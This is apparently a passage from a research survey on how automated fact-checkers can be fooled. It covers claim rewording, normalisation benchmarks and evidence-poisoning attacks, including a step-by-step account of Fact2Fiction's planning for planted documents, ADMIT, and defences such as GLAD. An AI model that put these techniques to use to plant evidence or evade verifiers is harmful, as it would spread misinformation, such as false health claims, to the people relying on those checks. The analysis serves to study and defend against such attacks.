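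The researchers also tested 721 new claims, mostly from fact-checking organisations that run WhatsApp tip lines, where users send in messages they want checked. MPNet scored 0.525 without any fix and 0.621 with the best combination of fixes, which closed most of the gap to NV-Embed's 0.640. But NV-Embed had scored at least 0.94 on the edited tweets. Unfamiliar topics and longer messages therefore seem to lower scores much more than the artificial edits do, and high scores on edited benchmark claims are a poor guide to how well matching will work on new rumors.

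### Casual restatement

The problem predates current language models. In *How Robust are Fact Checking Systems on Colloquial Claims?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained a language model on conversations and used it to restate FEVER claims casually. For example, the claim that *Kung Fu Panda* reached theaters in 2006 became a question about whether the listener had seen the film, followed by "It came out in 2006." One retriever's recall fell from 90.0% to 72.2% on the casual claims.

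Automatic filters removed about 94% of the candidates, including those that lost names or changed the meaning. The researchers selected the remaining candidates that sounded most like real dialogue, not the ones most likely to fool a verifier. People then checked every supported or refuted claim in the test set.

WikiAPI, the retriever that did so badly, finds Wikipedia pages by matching words in the claim. It treated "yes" and "there, there" as topics and returned pages about the band Yes and the novel *There There*. A retriever that compares meanings scored lower than WikiAPI on the original claims, but its score fell much less, from 84.0% to 79.6%.

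With WikiAPI, the best verifier's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 60.9%. It also fell with gold evidence, from 77.5% to 67.7%, which shows that retrieval wasn't the only problem. Kim and colleagues had retrained the verifiers on casual claims before testing them, so unfamiliarity with the style can't fully explain the drop.

Later work suggests that missing context is part of the difficulty. Park and Zubiaga (2026), in *BiCon-Gate*, studied claims made in conversations, 42.1% of which contain a pronoun such as "he" or "it". Correcting contractions, punctuation and capitals barely changed the results. Replacing pronouns with the names they stood for raised the recall of a keyword search from 73.9% to 76.5%, but accuracy over the whole process fell slightly, from 34.9% to 34.1%. A wrong name can lead the verifier to the wrong evidence. Using the replacement only when it passed a consistency check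 raised accuracy to 35.5%, though all three accuracy figures are low for a task with three possible labels.

Informal claims remain hard for newer systems. In tests by Usmanova and colleagues, the best retriever's top five results included 73% of the relevant documents for expert-written biomedical claims, but only 12% for climate claims from social media. The retriever also had to search about 394,000 abstracts for the climate claims, compared with 5,000 for the biomedical claims, so informal wording explains only part of the difference.

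### How claims change along a chain

Claims often pass through several people, and errors can build up. Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019), in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, measured this with 16 abstracts from a medical journal. Online workers shortened each abstract in five steps, from about 2,000 characters to 64, and each worker saw only the previous worker's summary. Other workers wrote summaries of the same lengths directly from the original. Comparing the two sets of summaries separates the distortion caused by retelling from that caused by shortening.

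The chain summaries stated the abstract's conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often than direct summaries of the same length. The workers had instructions to keep the most important information, and nobody was trying to mislead anyone. However, a good summary early in the chain could remove distracting detail and make later versions more accurate than direct summaries.

Retelling can preserve how surprising a story is better than it preserves the facts. *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game* describes an experiment in which chains of three people retold short stories. The chains preserved surprise with high accuracy, even independently of the facts. A retold flu claim may therefore keep the miraculous recovery but lose the name of the drug.

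Language models also distort what they pass on. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate English texts into another language and then back into English, up to 100 times. In one chain through Thai, the original news story was about a lorry driver who was fined after his load fell on a car. The story was nearly intact after two rounds, but by the tenth a bus had been fined instead, and by the fiftieth the bus received compensation. Chains through French caused much less distortion. Few real claims go through even ten translations, and stronger models would probably make fewer mistakes, so the early rounds are the most relevant.

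The instructions given to an AI also affect how much it changes a claim. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated an experiment in which 15 AI agents passed on a message, and found that the meaning decayed significantly faster without the instruction to be accurate. People who ask a chatbot to make a post funnier or shorter don't usually ask it to be accurate. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) reports that a model's small biases can accumulate and pull texts towards a typical level of positivity, difficulty or length. Differently worded posts may then become more alike, which would erase an attacker's careful phrasing.

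### What the attacker loses and gains

A phrasing tuned to fool a verifier keeps its full effect only in exact copies, such as reposts and forwarded messages. Suppose the seller's tuned post escapes a warning 40% of the time, and ordinary wordings of the same claim escape 10% of the time. If 30% of the posts that reach the platform are exact copies and retelling removes the trick from the rest, the overall rate is

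0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = 19%

The seller would have got 10% without any effort, so tuning adds 9 points instead of 30.

But the seller can also benefit from versions that nobody designed. If 1,000 people each word the flu claim differently and matching misses 5% of them, 50 versions will carry no warning. Those versions should spread further than the labeled ones. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Martel and Rand, who found that warning labels reduce sharing even among people who strongly distrust fact-checkers. As users copy the unlabeled posts, evasive wordings would become more common, much as if the Oracle attacker had selected them.

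The evidence for this predicted selection effect is thin. Magomere and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Yan, Lin and Chung, in which altered versions of Covid-19 claims were more likely to spread widely on Twitter than unaltered ones. That fits the prediction, but people may also have altered claims to make them more appealing, whether or not the originals had labels.

### Natural variation as a baseline

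Ordinary rewording takes no effort from the seller, so a deliberate attack is worth the effort only if it does better. Published success rates often don't show whether it does. The survey by Liu and colleagues counts typos and casual restatement as attacks, although users produce both without meaning to fool anyone. Casual restatement alone lowered the accuracy of Kim and colleagues' best verifier by 12.9 points, so a deliberate attack that caused a similar drop under the same conditions would have added nothing.

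Of the attacks in the earlier sections, Leite and colleagues' persuasive rewording has the most useful comparison. They compared it with neutral paraphrasing and found that randomly chosen persuasion techniques lowered accuracy on FEVER more. The CAMOUFLAGE and DECEIVE-AFC papers mainly compare their attacks with small edits, and those comparisons don't show whether a deliberate rewrite works better than a customer's retelling.

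A fair baseline would use the same claims, verifier, validity checks and number of tries as the attack. If the attacker keeps the most successful of ten rewrites, the baseline should keep the most successful of ten ordinary rewordings. Ideally, these should come from real users, such as in tip-line messages, because GPT-4o's imitations may be too tidy. An attack that only matches this baseline still exposes a weakness in the verifier, but the remedy is to improve how the verifier handles everyday language rather than to look for signs of an attacker.

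## Verifiers that rewrite the claim before checking it

Many verifiers reword a claim before checking it, because a short, plain sentence is easier to search for and judge. This rewording is the interpretation step, *N*, which the attacker doesn't control. If the verifier replaces the seller's careful phrasing of the flu claim with its own, the seller's phrasing may lose its effect. But the verifier may misread the post and check a claim that nobody made.

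### One post, three rewrites

Suppose the antibiotics seller posts: "Whole family down with it last week. Amoxicillin reportedly had us all well again within a day. Doctors won't tell you this! #flu" The table shows this post after each of three kinds of rewriting. A real verifier may combine them or skip some.

| Step | Result | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation reduces the post to one checkable claim | "Amoxicillin reportedly cured a family of it within a day." | The verifier picks the claim about doctors instead |
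| Adding context explains what "it" is | "Amoxicillin reportedly cured a family of the flu within a day." | The verifier overlooks the hashtag and guesses strep throat, which amoxicillin does treat |
| Simplification removes hedges and difficult wording | "Amoxicillin cures the flu within a day." | The verifier turns a story about one family into a general claim |

The final version is easy to refute, and the seller can no longer use "reportedly" as a defense. But it claims more than the post literally does, and the family may really have felt better the next day. The verifier has to decide whether to check the literal words or what readers will take from them.

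### CheckThat! 2025 Task 2

The 2025 CheckThat! competition included a claim normalisation task in 20 languages. Sundriyal, Chakraborty and Nakov (2025), in *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 2 on Claim Normalization*, describe its 28,012 examples, which the organisers took from four existing datasets. Most examples pair a social media post with the claim a fact-checker wrote when checking it. The 18 participating teams had training examples for 13 languages, from 11,374 in English to 102 in Tamil, but none for the other seven.

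Some of the fact-checkers' claims stay close to the post. One German post complains that the country has the lowest incomes, the lowest pensions and the stupidest voters, and the normalised claim omits the remark about voters. Other claims state something the post only implies. An English post lists diseases that still have no vaccine, then asks about a Covid vaccine developed in less than a year. The normalised claim is that the lack of vaccines for those diseases should deter people from getting the Covid one.

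The organisers scored each output with METEOR, a measure from machine translation. It matches the words in an output with those in a reference text, here the fact-checker's claim, and also gives credit for shared word stems and synonyms (Almada, Mariano and colleagues, 2025, *AKCIT-FN at CheckThat! 2025*). Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Language | Training examples | Organisers' baseline | Best score | Winning team |
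|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11,374 | 0.287 | 0.457 | dfkinit2b |
| Spanish | 3,458 | 0.329 | 0.608 | DS@GT |
| Thai | 244 | 0.202 | 0.586 | DS@GT |
| Tamil | 102 | 0.186 | 0.632 | dfkinit2b |
| Dutch | 0 | 0.075 | 0.200 | dfkinit2b |
| Korean | 0 | 0.023 | 0.134 | dfkinit2b |

Two teams won all 20 languages between them. The dfkinit2b team came first in 13, including all seven without training data. For most languages, the team generated a claim with each of five methods, converted the claims into embeddings and chose the claim whose embedding was closest to the average (Anikina, Vykopal and colleagues, 2025, *dfkinit2b at CheckThat! 2025*). This discards a single odd reading, but it can't help when most of the methods make the same mistake.

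DS@GT won in the other seven languages. Pramov, Ma and Patel (2025), in *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025*, noticed that many test posts were nearly identical to training posts. Their program therefore looks for a similar training post and reuses its claim. If it finds none, GPT-4o-mini writes a new claim. A platform could sensibly do the same, because people often share identical text. But if the similarity threshold is too low, the program could assign the seller's claim to a post that contradicts it.

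The duplicates also make scores hard to interpret. Anikina and colleagues tested the open model Qwen3-32B on English posts from the development data. It scored 0.258 without examples and 0.587 with ten similar examples from the training data. After they filtered out duplicates and badly matched pairs, the score with examples fell to 0.432.

### Why a high score can mean the wrong claim

*OpenFact at CheckThat! 2025* (Sawiński, Węcel and Księżniak, 2025) shows how poorly METEOR measures meaning. Its reference claim is that dandelion root can kill 98% of cancer cells within 48 hours. The table gives METEOR scores out of 100 for four possible outputs.

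| Output | METEOR | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Dandelion is able to *grow* 98% of cancer cells within 4 hours | 84 | Reverses the claim |
| Dandelion is able to kill *1%* of cancer cells within 4 hours | 84 | Changes both numbers |
| Dandelion kills 98% of cancer cells within 2 days | 63 | None, apart from the missing "root" |
| Dandelion kills nearly all cancer cells in 2 days | 25 | Slightly vaguer |

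A verifier that received either of the top-scoring outputs would check the wrong claim.

The reference can also be incomplete. One post in the data reports that members of an Indian party, the AIUDF, shouted a pro-Pakistan slogan at Silchar Airport. The reference omits both the party and the airport, and a Llama 3.1 output that included them scored only 17. Fact-checkers also make different choices about the same text. Pramov and colleagues found two copies of a post saying that Mike Pence had unfollowed Donald Trump and put Joe Biden and Kamala Harris in his Twitter banner. One copy's reference mentions both actions, while the other's mentions only the banner.

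Some posts don't contain the claim at all. One mainly urges people to share a video, while its reference claim is that Spanish radio is broadcasting Sanskrit verses, which no program could work out without the video. Sawiński and colleagues removed examples with problems like this from their training and development data, along with mixed-language pairs and content that broke their model provider's rules. Only about a third of the examples remained.

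Such filtering can also remove useful examples. Sharma, Suneesh and colleagues (2025), in *TIFIN at CheckThat! 2025*, dropped pairs in which the post and the claim had too few words in common. In one dropped pair, the post admires health workers who carry dead Covid patients with one hand, and the claim is that authorities planted empty body bags. Sharma and colleagues call the claim unrelated, but the post is probably sarcastic, implying that a body bag someone can lift with one hand must be empty. A program trained without such examples may learn to restate posts literally, which would help an attacker who only hints at a false claim.

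A more useful test is whether rewriting improves verdicts. In *Understanding before verifying*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied programs that check whether a scientific paper describes its sources accurately. Their system isolates the part of a sentence that the source should support, rewrites it from the source's perspective and joins its assertions into one clear sentence. It raised average scores by 10% to 12% over an older design that used the raw sentence, and all 18 models tested improved. The new system also used a stronger retriever, so the gain can't be attributed to rewriting alone. The quality of the evidence affected the verdicts much more than the form of the claim did, which suggests that rewriting helps mainly by improving the search.

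### Simplifying CAMOUFLAGE's rewrites

CAMOUFLAGE's successful rewrites were longer, more hedged and harder to read than the original claims. Bethany and Chiang therefore tested a defence in which GPT-4o simplifies a claim before the verifier checks it. They instructed GPT-4o to keep the exact meaning but remove unnecessary complexity and ambiguous qualifiers. The simplified claims were easier to read than the attacks, though still harder than the originals.

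| System | ASR without defence | ASR with defence | Successful attacks that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 30.35% | 10.57% | 35% |
| Verifact | 40.34% | 20.77% | 51% |
| ClaimBuster | 97.02% | 58.28% | 60% |
| Perplexity | 19.95% | 10.43% | 52% |

Bethany and colleagues summarize this as a reduction of up to 65.18%, the result for ICL. On the other three systems, at least half of the successful attacks still worked. ClaimBuster benefited least, probably because it matches keywords, and simplifying a sentence doesn't necessarily restore the original keywords.

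### Would some of the attacks have failed anyway?

Bethany and Chiang applied the defence only to rewrites that had already fooled the verifier. CAMOUFLAGE stops at the first wrong verdict, but the verifier might not repeat that verdict, because the models' answers vary and the three newer systems search the live web, where results change.

Suppose that, for some claims, every rewrite has a 30% chance of fooling the verifier each time the attacker submits it. Ten tries would produce at least one success about 97% of the time. But if the attacker resubmitted the successful rewrite unchanged, it would fail 70% of the time. A defence that did nothing would therefore appear to stop 70% of the attacks on these claims, which is more than simplification stopped on any system.

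Some of CAMOUFLAGE's successes were surely more reliable than that, but the researchers don't report the test that would show how many. They would have to resubmit each successful rewrite without simplifying it, ideally several times and on the same day as the simplified version. On ICL, 35% of the successful attacks survived simplification. If 65% would have survived an unchanged rerun, simplification itself stopped only 30% of them. ClaimBuster's keyword matching probably gives more consistent answers, so more of its improvement is likely due to simplification.

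The defended success rates also leave out rewrites that failed to fool the verifier before simplification. Simplification could make some of those succeed, for example by removing the false part of a claim. Bethany and Chiang also do not report how often the verifiers judged ordinary claims correctly after simplification. The defence would be of little use if it caused many new mistakes on ordinary posts.

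### An attacker who expects the rewrite

Bethany and Chiang did not test an *adaptive attacker*, one who knows about a defence and designs the attack around it. To do so, they would run CAMOUFLAGE from the beginning with the simplifier in front of the verifier. All ten queries would then pass through both, and the attack would keep only wording that survived simplification.

An attacker facing a verifier that rewrites claims would probably have to rely less on long sentences and hedges, because a simplifier can remove extra words. Vagueness, one of the most effective tactics in the experiment by Leite and colleagues, might work better, because the simplifier can't recover a name or number that was never in the text.

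*DECEIVE-AFC* is the 2026 study that comes closest to attacking interpretation, because the verifiers it targets write their own search queries. It suggests but does not test two defences: training models on pairs of original and attacked claims, and checking the verifier's interpretation and search queries before it reaches a verdict.

Two studies of planted documents tested rewriting as a defence, but in question-answering systems rather than fact-checkers. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) reports that rewording users' questions typically reduced the attack's success at getting its document into the top five results by less than 10%. When the attacker prepared the document for several likely rewordings, the attack worked as well as before or better. In *MIRAGE* (2025), where the attack already prepares for a range of possible questions, rewording lowered its success rate only from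 78.34% to 75.10%.

These results may understate how well rewriting protects a fact-checker from reworded claims, because a planted document can remain relevant when the question changes, whereas a trick that depends on one phrasing stops working. They still show why a defence needs testing against an attacker who expects it. Such an attacker can use a similar language model to predict how the verifier will restate a claim. Some also plant evidence that answers the sub-questions a verifier is likely to ask.

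### How rewriting creates new errors

A verifier can make several of these mistakes without any attack, such as dropping a detail that matters. Anikina and colleagues give the example of a post about 2,000 drones lifting a 40-ton truck, which the fact-checker's claim reduces to thousands of drones lifting a truck. A video of drones lifting a much lighter truck would support the shortened claim but not the original. Dropping a detail can also make a true claim false, as when "Antibiotics help flu patients who develop bacterial pneumonia" becomes "Antibiotics help flu patients."

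A verifier that rewrites a claim to clarify it can also add a qualifier. When Sawiński and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 to improve its claim about the airport slogans, it added "allegedly", which wasn't in the post. Hedges like this can make a false claim literally true, as in some of CAMOUFLAGE's rewrites.

Posts can also be ambiguous. Sharma and colleagues mention a claim about "Bird", which could mean the scooter company or an animal. A cautious verifier could ask for more context or check both meanings. Pramov and colleagues instead told their model always to give its best guess and never to say it needed more information. That makes sense in a competition that scores every output, but in a real verifier it would hide the uncertainty. For example, if the verifier takes the seller's "it" to mean strep throat, it will correctly confirm that amoxicillin works, and readers will see "true" under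 a post about flu.

The verifier may correct a false claim before checking it, as Mistral-7B did with a film's release year in the *AtomEval* experiments. A model with medical knowledge could similarly change "Amoxicillin cures the flu" to the true claim "Amoxicillin treats bacterial infections".

*AtomEval*'s check could catch some of these errors if the verifier applied it to its own restatements. Testing whether the original claim follows from the restatement would expose lost details and silent corrections. Testing whether the restatement follows from the original would expose additions and exaggerations, but it would also reject the useful step from "amoxicillin reportedly cured my family" to "amoxicillin cures the flu". *AtomEval* tests only rewrites of explicit claims, so its experiments don't cover posts that merely imply one. A verifier could check the literal and implied claims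 separately and print each beside its verdict. A reader who sees "True: amoxicillin treats strep throat" under a post about flu could then at least tell that the verifier checked a different claim.

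## Planted evidence when the attacker does not choose the question

The antibiotics seller can also leave the flu claim alone and publish web pages for verifiers to find. Customers then ask about antibiotics in their own words, each verifier writes its own searches, and the seller controls only part of the evidence, *E*. Retelling and normalisation can't strip out the seller's phrasing, because the seller's text never passes through them. But the attack works only if the pages turn up in the verifier's searches and outweigh the other evidence it finds.

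### Hiding evidence and planting it

Abdelnabi and Fritz (2022), in *Fact-Saboteurs*, set out a threat model for attacks on evidence. It has four parts:

- *Targets.* Camouflaging hides the evidence that would settle a claim, so that the verifier answers "not enough information". Planting supplies evidence for a false claim, so that the verifier answers "true".
- *Constraints.* Some attackers can replace existing text, while others can only add to it. On a closely watched page, they may also have to keep most of the content intact.
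- *Capabilities.* An attacker may need a language model to write evidence, or a retrieval model to find the sentences worth changing.
- *Knowledge.* An attacker may have the target's own retrieval model or only a substitute, and all or part of its training data.

Both targets have precedents on Wikipedia, where people have deleted mentions of political scandals and changed the description of a medical procedure from "controversial" to "well documented and studied".

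The main experiments attacked KGAT, a verifier that picks the five Wikipedia sentences most relevant to a FEVER claim and judges the claim from those. The planting attacks in the table added only two sentences per claim.

| Attack | Original evidence | Accuracy on true claims | Accuracy on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Kept | 89.0% | 71.2% |
| Hide key words with look-alike characters | Replaced | 25.9% | 42.6% |
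| Paraphrase the evidence without the key detail | Replaced | 51.0% | 54.3% |
| Add a version of the evidence that agrees with the claim | Kept | not tested | 38.4% |
| Add newly written supporting sentences | Kept | not tested | 42.0% |

The paraphrasing attack is hard to spot because it doesn't have to introduce anything false. An editor could shorten "Antibiotics act on bacteria and do nothing against flu viruses" to "Antibiotics act on bacteria". The page would still be accurate, but it would refute the flu claim less directly.

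Camouflaging works only if the attacker can replace the original evidence. In one comparison, replacing evidence with a look-alike version reduced accuracy on true claims to 39.7%, but adding it alongside the original left accuracy at 88.3%. Planting works almost as well when the original stays in place. Evidence rewritten to agree with false claims lowered accuracy to 49.2% when it replaced the original and to 51.2% when it was added. The seller can't edit a health agency's website, so planting is the realistic option.

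Abdelnabi and Fritz suspect that planting works because verifiers look for any sentence that agrees with the claim and give too little weight to those that disagree. When they planted evidence against true claims, KGAT often kept its "Supported" verdict even if most of the retrieved evidence contradicted the claim. Planting therefore worked much better for evasion than for sabotage, at least against verifiers of that generation.

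Planted text also has to address the claim closely. In *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, by Du, Bosselut and Manning, machine-written articles cut KGAT's accuracy from 70.8% to 29.0%, and a single planted sentence per claim was enough to cut it to 34.1%. Adding 74 million documents from real online news instead, selected by keyword, reduced accuracy only to 67.1%.

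The attack did the most damage where genuine evidence was missing. KGAT's accuracy fell from 72.5% to 42.5% on claims that Wikipedia refuted, and from 69.0% to 15.6% on claims it could not settle. Du and colleagues connect this to *data voids*, topics on which a search finds little reliable information. The flu claim is a poor target by this standard because many medical sources contradict it. A claim about a new brand of pill that no medical source has mentioned would be a better one.

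### When the claim arrives in different words

Du and colleagues gave their article generator the exact claim that the verifier would later check, and in about 20% of cases the generator copied it. They acknowledge that a real attacker wouldn't usually know the wording, so the planted text would match the claim less well.

Abdelnabi and Fritz paraphrased the claims after preparing the planted evidence, to test whether it still worked. With rewritten evidence added, KGAT classified 40.5% of false claims correctly in their original wording and 39.1% after paraphrasing. With newly written supporting sentences, the figures were 44.1% and 41.3%. The planted evidence was therefore no less effective when the wording changed. The survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) also notes that poisoned evidence may keep working across different queries.

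However, the paraphrases were mild. Each had to keep every name in the original claim, and the researchers dropped any that changed KGAT's verdict without an attack, which left about 70% of the data. Customers who ask whether "amoxicillin" is worth taking for "a bad cold" change a claim's wording more than these paraphrases did. Many verifiers also reword the question before they search.

### How Fact2Fiction predicts a verifier's questions

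KGAT checks a claim as a single unit, but many newer verifiers split it into sub-questions. For the flu claim, these might be what causes flu, whether antibiotics affect viruses, and what trials of amoxicillin have found. A page that only repeats "Antibiotics cure the flu" may not contain an answer to any of them.

*FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a false claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. An older attack, PoisonedRAG, plants statements about the claim as a whole, such as one that Connery's friends confirm the letter. But a verifier can still expose the claim with a single sub-question about where the story first appeared, because it can find that the source was Scoopertino, a satirical website.

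Fact2Fiction tries to answer the sub-questions before the verifier asks them. The attacker knows the claim and can submit it to the verifier beforehand to see the verdict and justification, but can't see the sub-questions, the searches or the retrieved evidence. The attack has four planning steps:

1. A language model imitates a fact-checker and splits the claim into up to ten sub-questions.
2. It plans a false answer to each one. The answers have to agree with one another and contradict the published justification.
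3. It scores how much each sub-question mattered to the justification and divides the planned documents accordingly. If one sub-question has half the total score and the attacker can plant eight documents, four of them will address it.
4. It predicts up to five search queries for each sub-question. Each planted document begins with one of them, so that the verifier's retrieval model rates the document as a close match.

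The justification makes the second step much more precise. One verifier rejected a claim that New Zealand's Food Bill bans gardening, on the grounds that the bill affirms people's right to grow food for themselves. The attacker then plans evidence that strict registration rules severely limit growing food for personal use, since only asserting that the bill restricts gardening wouldn't address the verifier's reason.

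### Results with 1% and 8% planted documents

He and colleagues attacked two fact-checking systems, DEFAME and InFact, both running on OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini. DECEIVE-AFC also targeted DEFAME. InFact writes out its sub-questions and won a 2024 fact-checking competition based on AVeriTeC. From a set of 500 AVeriTeC claims, they used the ones each system initially judged correctly, 269 for DEFAME and 274 for InFact.

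Each claim has an average of 823 saved documents, so a budget of 1% means about eight planted documents per claim, and 8% means about 66. The attack success rates below count only complete reversals, from Supported to Refuted or vice versa, and combine evasion with sabotage.

| Attack | DEFAME, 1% | DEFAME, 8% | InFact, 1% | InFact, 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 33.5% | 42.4% | 35.8% | 45.3% |
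| Fact2Fiction | 42.4% | 63.6% | 46.0% | 59.9% |
| Fact2Fiction without predicted queries | 39.4% | 49.4% | 43.4% | 47.8% |
| Fact2Fiction with answers not based on the justification | 40.9% | 59.9% | 43.4% | 53.3% |
| Fact2Fiction with documents spread evenly | 34.6% | 59.6% | 33.6% | 56.9% |

Fact2Fiction beat PoisonedRAG by 8.9 to 21.2 percentage points across these two systems and four budgets from 1% to 8%. Its advantage at 1% was only one point against a simple verifier that searched with the claim itself. Splitting a claim into sub-questions therefore protects a verifier much less from attackers who predict the sub-questions than from attackers who ignore them.

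A small share of planted documents can dominate the search results. When 1% of the documents were planted, they made up 65% of what DEFAME retrieved, and when 8% were planted, they made up 95%. An attacker who controls that much of the results has little genuine evidence to overcome.

The results also depend on the verifier's model. A longer version of the paper, *Fact2Fiction* (2025), reports that the success rate against DEFAME at 1% fell from 42.4% to 24.4% when DEFAME ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and to 25.5% on DeepSeek-V3. The attack's advantage over PoisonedRAG shrank to between 3 and 4 points. The paper describes the attack as effective regardless of the model, but this is true only in that it still beat PoisonedRAG. None of these models is close to the best available in late 2026.

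### Poor predictions and hidden justifications

No experiment gave Fact2Fiction deliberately wrong sub-questions. The closest test removed the predicted search queries and started every document with the main claim instead. This weakened the attack by about 3 points at 1% but by 12 to 14 points at 8%, which erased most of its advantage over PoisonedRAG. The documents still answered the predicted sub-questions, so an attacker who guessed those wrong too would probably do worse. PoisonedRAG's results show roughly how well an attacker does without predicting any sub-questions.

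Two of the planning steps use the justification, and the researchers removed them only one at a time. At the 1% budget, dividing the documents evenly reduced the attack's effectiveness by 7.8 points on DEFAME and 12.4 on InFact, leaving it about as effective as PoisonedRAG. At 8%, the reduction was only 3 to 4 points, since an attacker with 66 documents can cover every sub-question. Hiding justifications would therefore mainly hinder attackers who can plant only a few pages, and it would also prevent readers from judging the verdict.

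Paraphrasing claims before DEFAME and InFact checked them helped only a little, lowering Fact2Fiction's success rate to 39.4% on both systems at a 1% poisoning rate. Filtering out suspiciously similar groups of documents lowered it to about 26% on each, a relative reduction of about 40%. The Fact2Fiction paper calls existing defences ineffective, which understates the filter's effect. But the attack still caused some kind of wrong verdict on 47% of claims, often by leaving the verifier undecided.

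An attacker can also succeed without justifications or any other feedback from the target, as *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows. The attack collects the counter-evidence that a verifier would probably find, then revises each planted passage until a substitute verifier accepts it alongside that counter-evidence. With five planted passages per claim, the attack reversed an average of 86% of verdicts across 11 language models when the models read five passages, and 75% when they read ten.

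A verifier that wrote its own search queries was still vulnerable to ADMIT. In a test on four datasets, it retrieved at least 98% of the planted passages and gave the attacker's verdict on 88% to 94% of claims. The claims were mostly short and made a single point, so the verifier's queries probably stayed close to them. The attacker had also planted five passages, as many as each search returned. Fact2Fiction's targets checked more complicated political claims, whose sub-questions are harder to predict.

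ADMIT also supports the idea that data voids are the easiest targets. Its success rate on FEVER was 52% for claims that GPT-4o judged correctly both from memory and with genuine evidence, but 98% for claims on which GPT-4o could reach no verdict either way. One defence, in which the verifier judged each passage separately and took a majority vote, raised the success rate by an average of 21.3 points. Wu and colleagues suggest that a genuine passage often settles only part of a claim, so the verifier's verdict on it alone is "not enough information", while each planted passage is written to settle the whole claim.

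### Contaminated training evidence and the GLAD defence

Planted evidence can also affect a verifier during training, before anyone asks it a question. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, contaminated only a verifier's training evidence and had it retrieve clean evidence during testing. The attack therefore worked by training the verifier on wrong connections between evidence and verdicts, and the results don't show how it would handle a planted page during an actual check.

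The experiments used two datasets of real claims: RAWFC, which has three possible verdicts, and LIAR-RAW, which has six. A language model wrote five misleading sentences for every training claim. These sentences made up 3.1% of the training evidence in RAWFC and 7.4% in LIAR-RAW, but up to 35.2% of the sentences retrieved for a claim.

The largest loss in the initial tests was a 46.9% relative drop in F1 on LIAR-RAW, from 0.280 to 0.148. F1 combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1, so the verifier was weak to begin with. The result comes from a single training run, but averages over five runs in a similar setup showed losses of 48% and 50%. On RAWFC, the initial losses ranged from 1.1% to 15.2%. The larger loss on LIAR-RAW may be due to its six verdicts, which are harder to tell apart than RAWFC's three, or to its share of planted sentences, which was more than twice as high.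 The experiment can't separate these explanations.

The defence, GLAD, takes the 20 sentences that best match a claim and discards the 10 most suspicious. It calculates suspicion from two scores:

suspicion = 0.5 × *G* + 0.5 × *L*

*G* is high for a sentence whose meaning, as measured by embeddings, differs from that of the other 19. The idea is that genuine sentences about a claim tend to resemble one another, while a planted one has to match the claim but contradict the rest. To compute *L*, the program sorts the sentences into three groups by the words they use. *L* is high for a sentence that is in a small group or whose words are unlike those of the largest group. The program rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1.

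GLAD removed 70% to 86% of the planted sentences. It always discards half of its input, so random deletion would remove about 50% of them. *L* alone removed only 17% to 27%, which is worse than chance, but combining it with *G* worked better than *G* alone in every test.

The effect on verdicts is more impressive. With one of the two retrieval models, contamination lowered F1 on LIAR-RAW from 0.271 to 0.140, and GLAD raised it to 0.236. The share of the loss recovered was

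(0.236 − 0.140) / (0.271 − 0.140) = 73%

With the other retrieval model, GLAD recovered 80%. TrustRAG, which uses the same kind of clustering as the filter in the Fact2Fiction experiment, recovered 47% and 70%. On RAWFC the losses were too small for a meaningful comparison. GLAD barely changed the scores when there was no contamination, so an operator could leave it on all the time.

GLAD relies on most sentences being genuine. If an attacker fills 95% of the search results, as Fact2Fiction did on DEFAME, the few genuine sentences will look like outliers, and GLAD may discard them. Qazi and colleagues also did not test an adaptive attacker, who could copy the vocabulary of genuine evidence to lower *L*. They call this test the most pressing next step.

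### Would the pages appear in a real search?

Critics of these experiments can object that planting a page on the open web is much harder than adding a file to a database. All the studies above took the easier route:

| Study | Where the planted text went | What it still had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Mainly FEVER's Wikipedia collection | Rank among the best-matching sentences, after the researchers assumed that articles with suitable titles would be found |
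| Abdelnabi and Fritz | FEVER's Wikipedia collection | Rank among the five best sentences |
| He and colleagues | About 823 saved documents per claim | Rank among the five best for a query |
| Wu and colleagues | Collections of about 5,000 to 5.4 million passages | Rank among the five or ten best |
| Qazi and colleagues | Two sets of training evidence | Rank among the 3 to 20 best for a training claim |

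None of these tests required the planted page to rank in a live search engine's results. This omission matters most for Fact2Fiction, because AVeriTeC's saved documents came from Google searches. Planting a document directly among them skips the step at which Google might have ranked it too low to be retrieved. He et al. point out that the collection includes sites where anyone can post, but the fact that Google sometimes returns such pages doesn't show that it would return the attacker's.

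Qazi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Carlini and colleagues, which showed that an attacker could insert content into widely used datasets for under $60 by buying expired web domains or timing Wikipedia edits. These methods make attacks on saved collections realistic, but they don't help a page rank in a live search.

The published success rates therefore apply only when the search engine has already returned the attacker's pages. Suppose the seller's pages appear in 5% of the searches triggered by customers' questions, and mislead the verifier in 40% of those cases. Only 2% of the questions would then get a wrong answer because of the pages. The experiments provide estimates of how often the pages mislead the verifier once they appear, but not of how often they appear.

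The ranking problem is sometimes easy to solve. In March 2026, a televised consumer investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and posted fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials across the web. Several chatbots then named it among their top choices (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*). Nobody else had written about Apollo-9, so the fakes had no honest reviews to compete with. An attacker might need far more pages for a topic with more coverage, which is one reason to build a network of propaganda sites.

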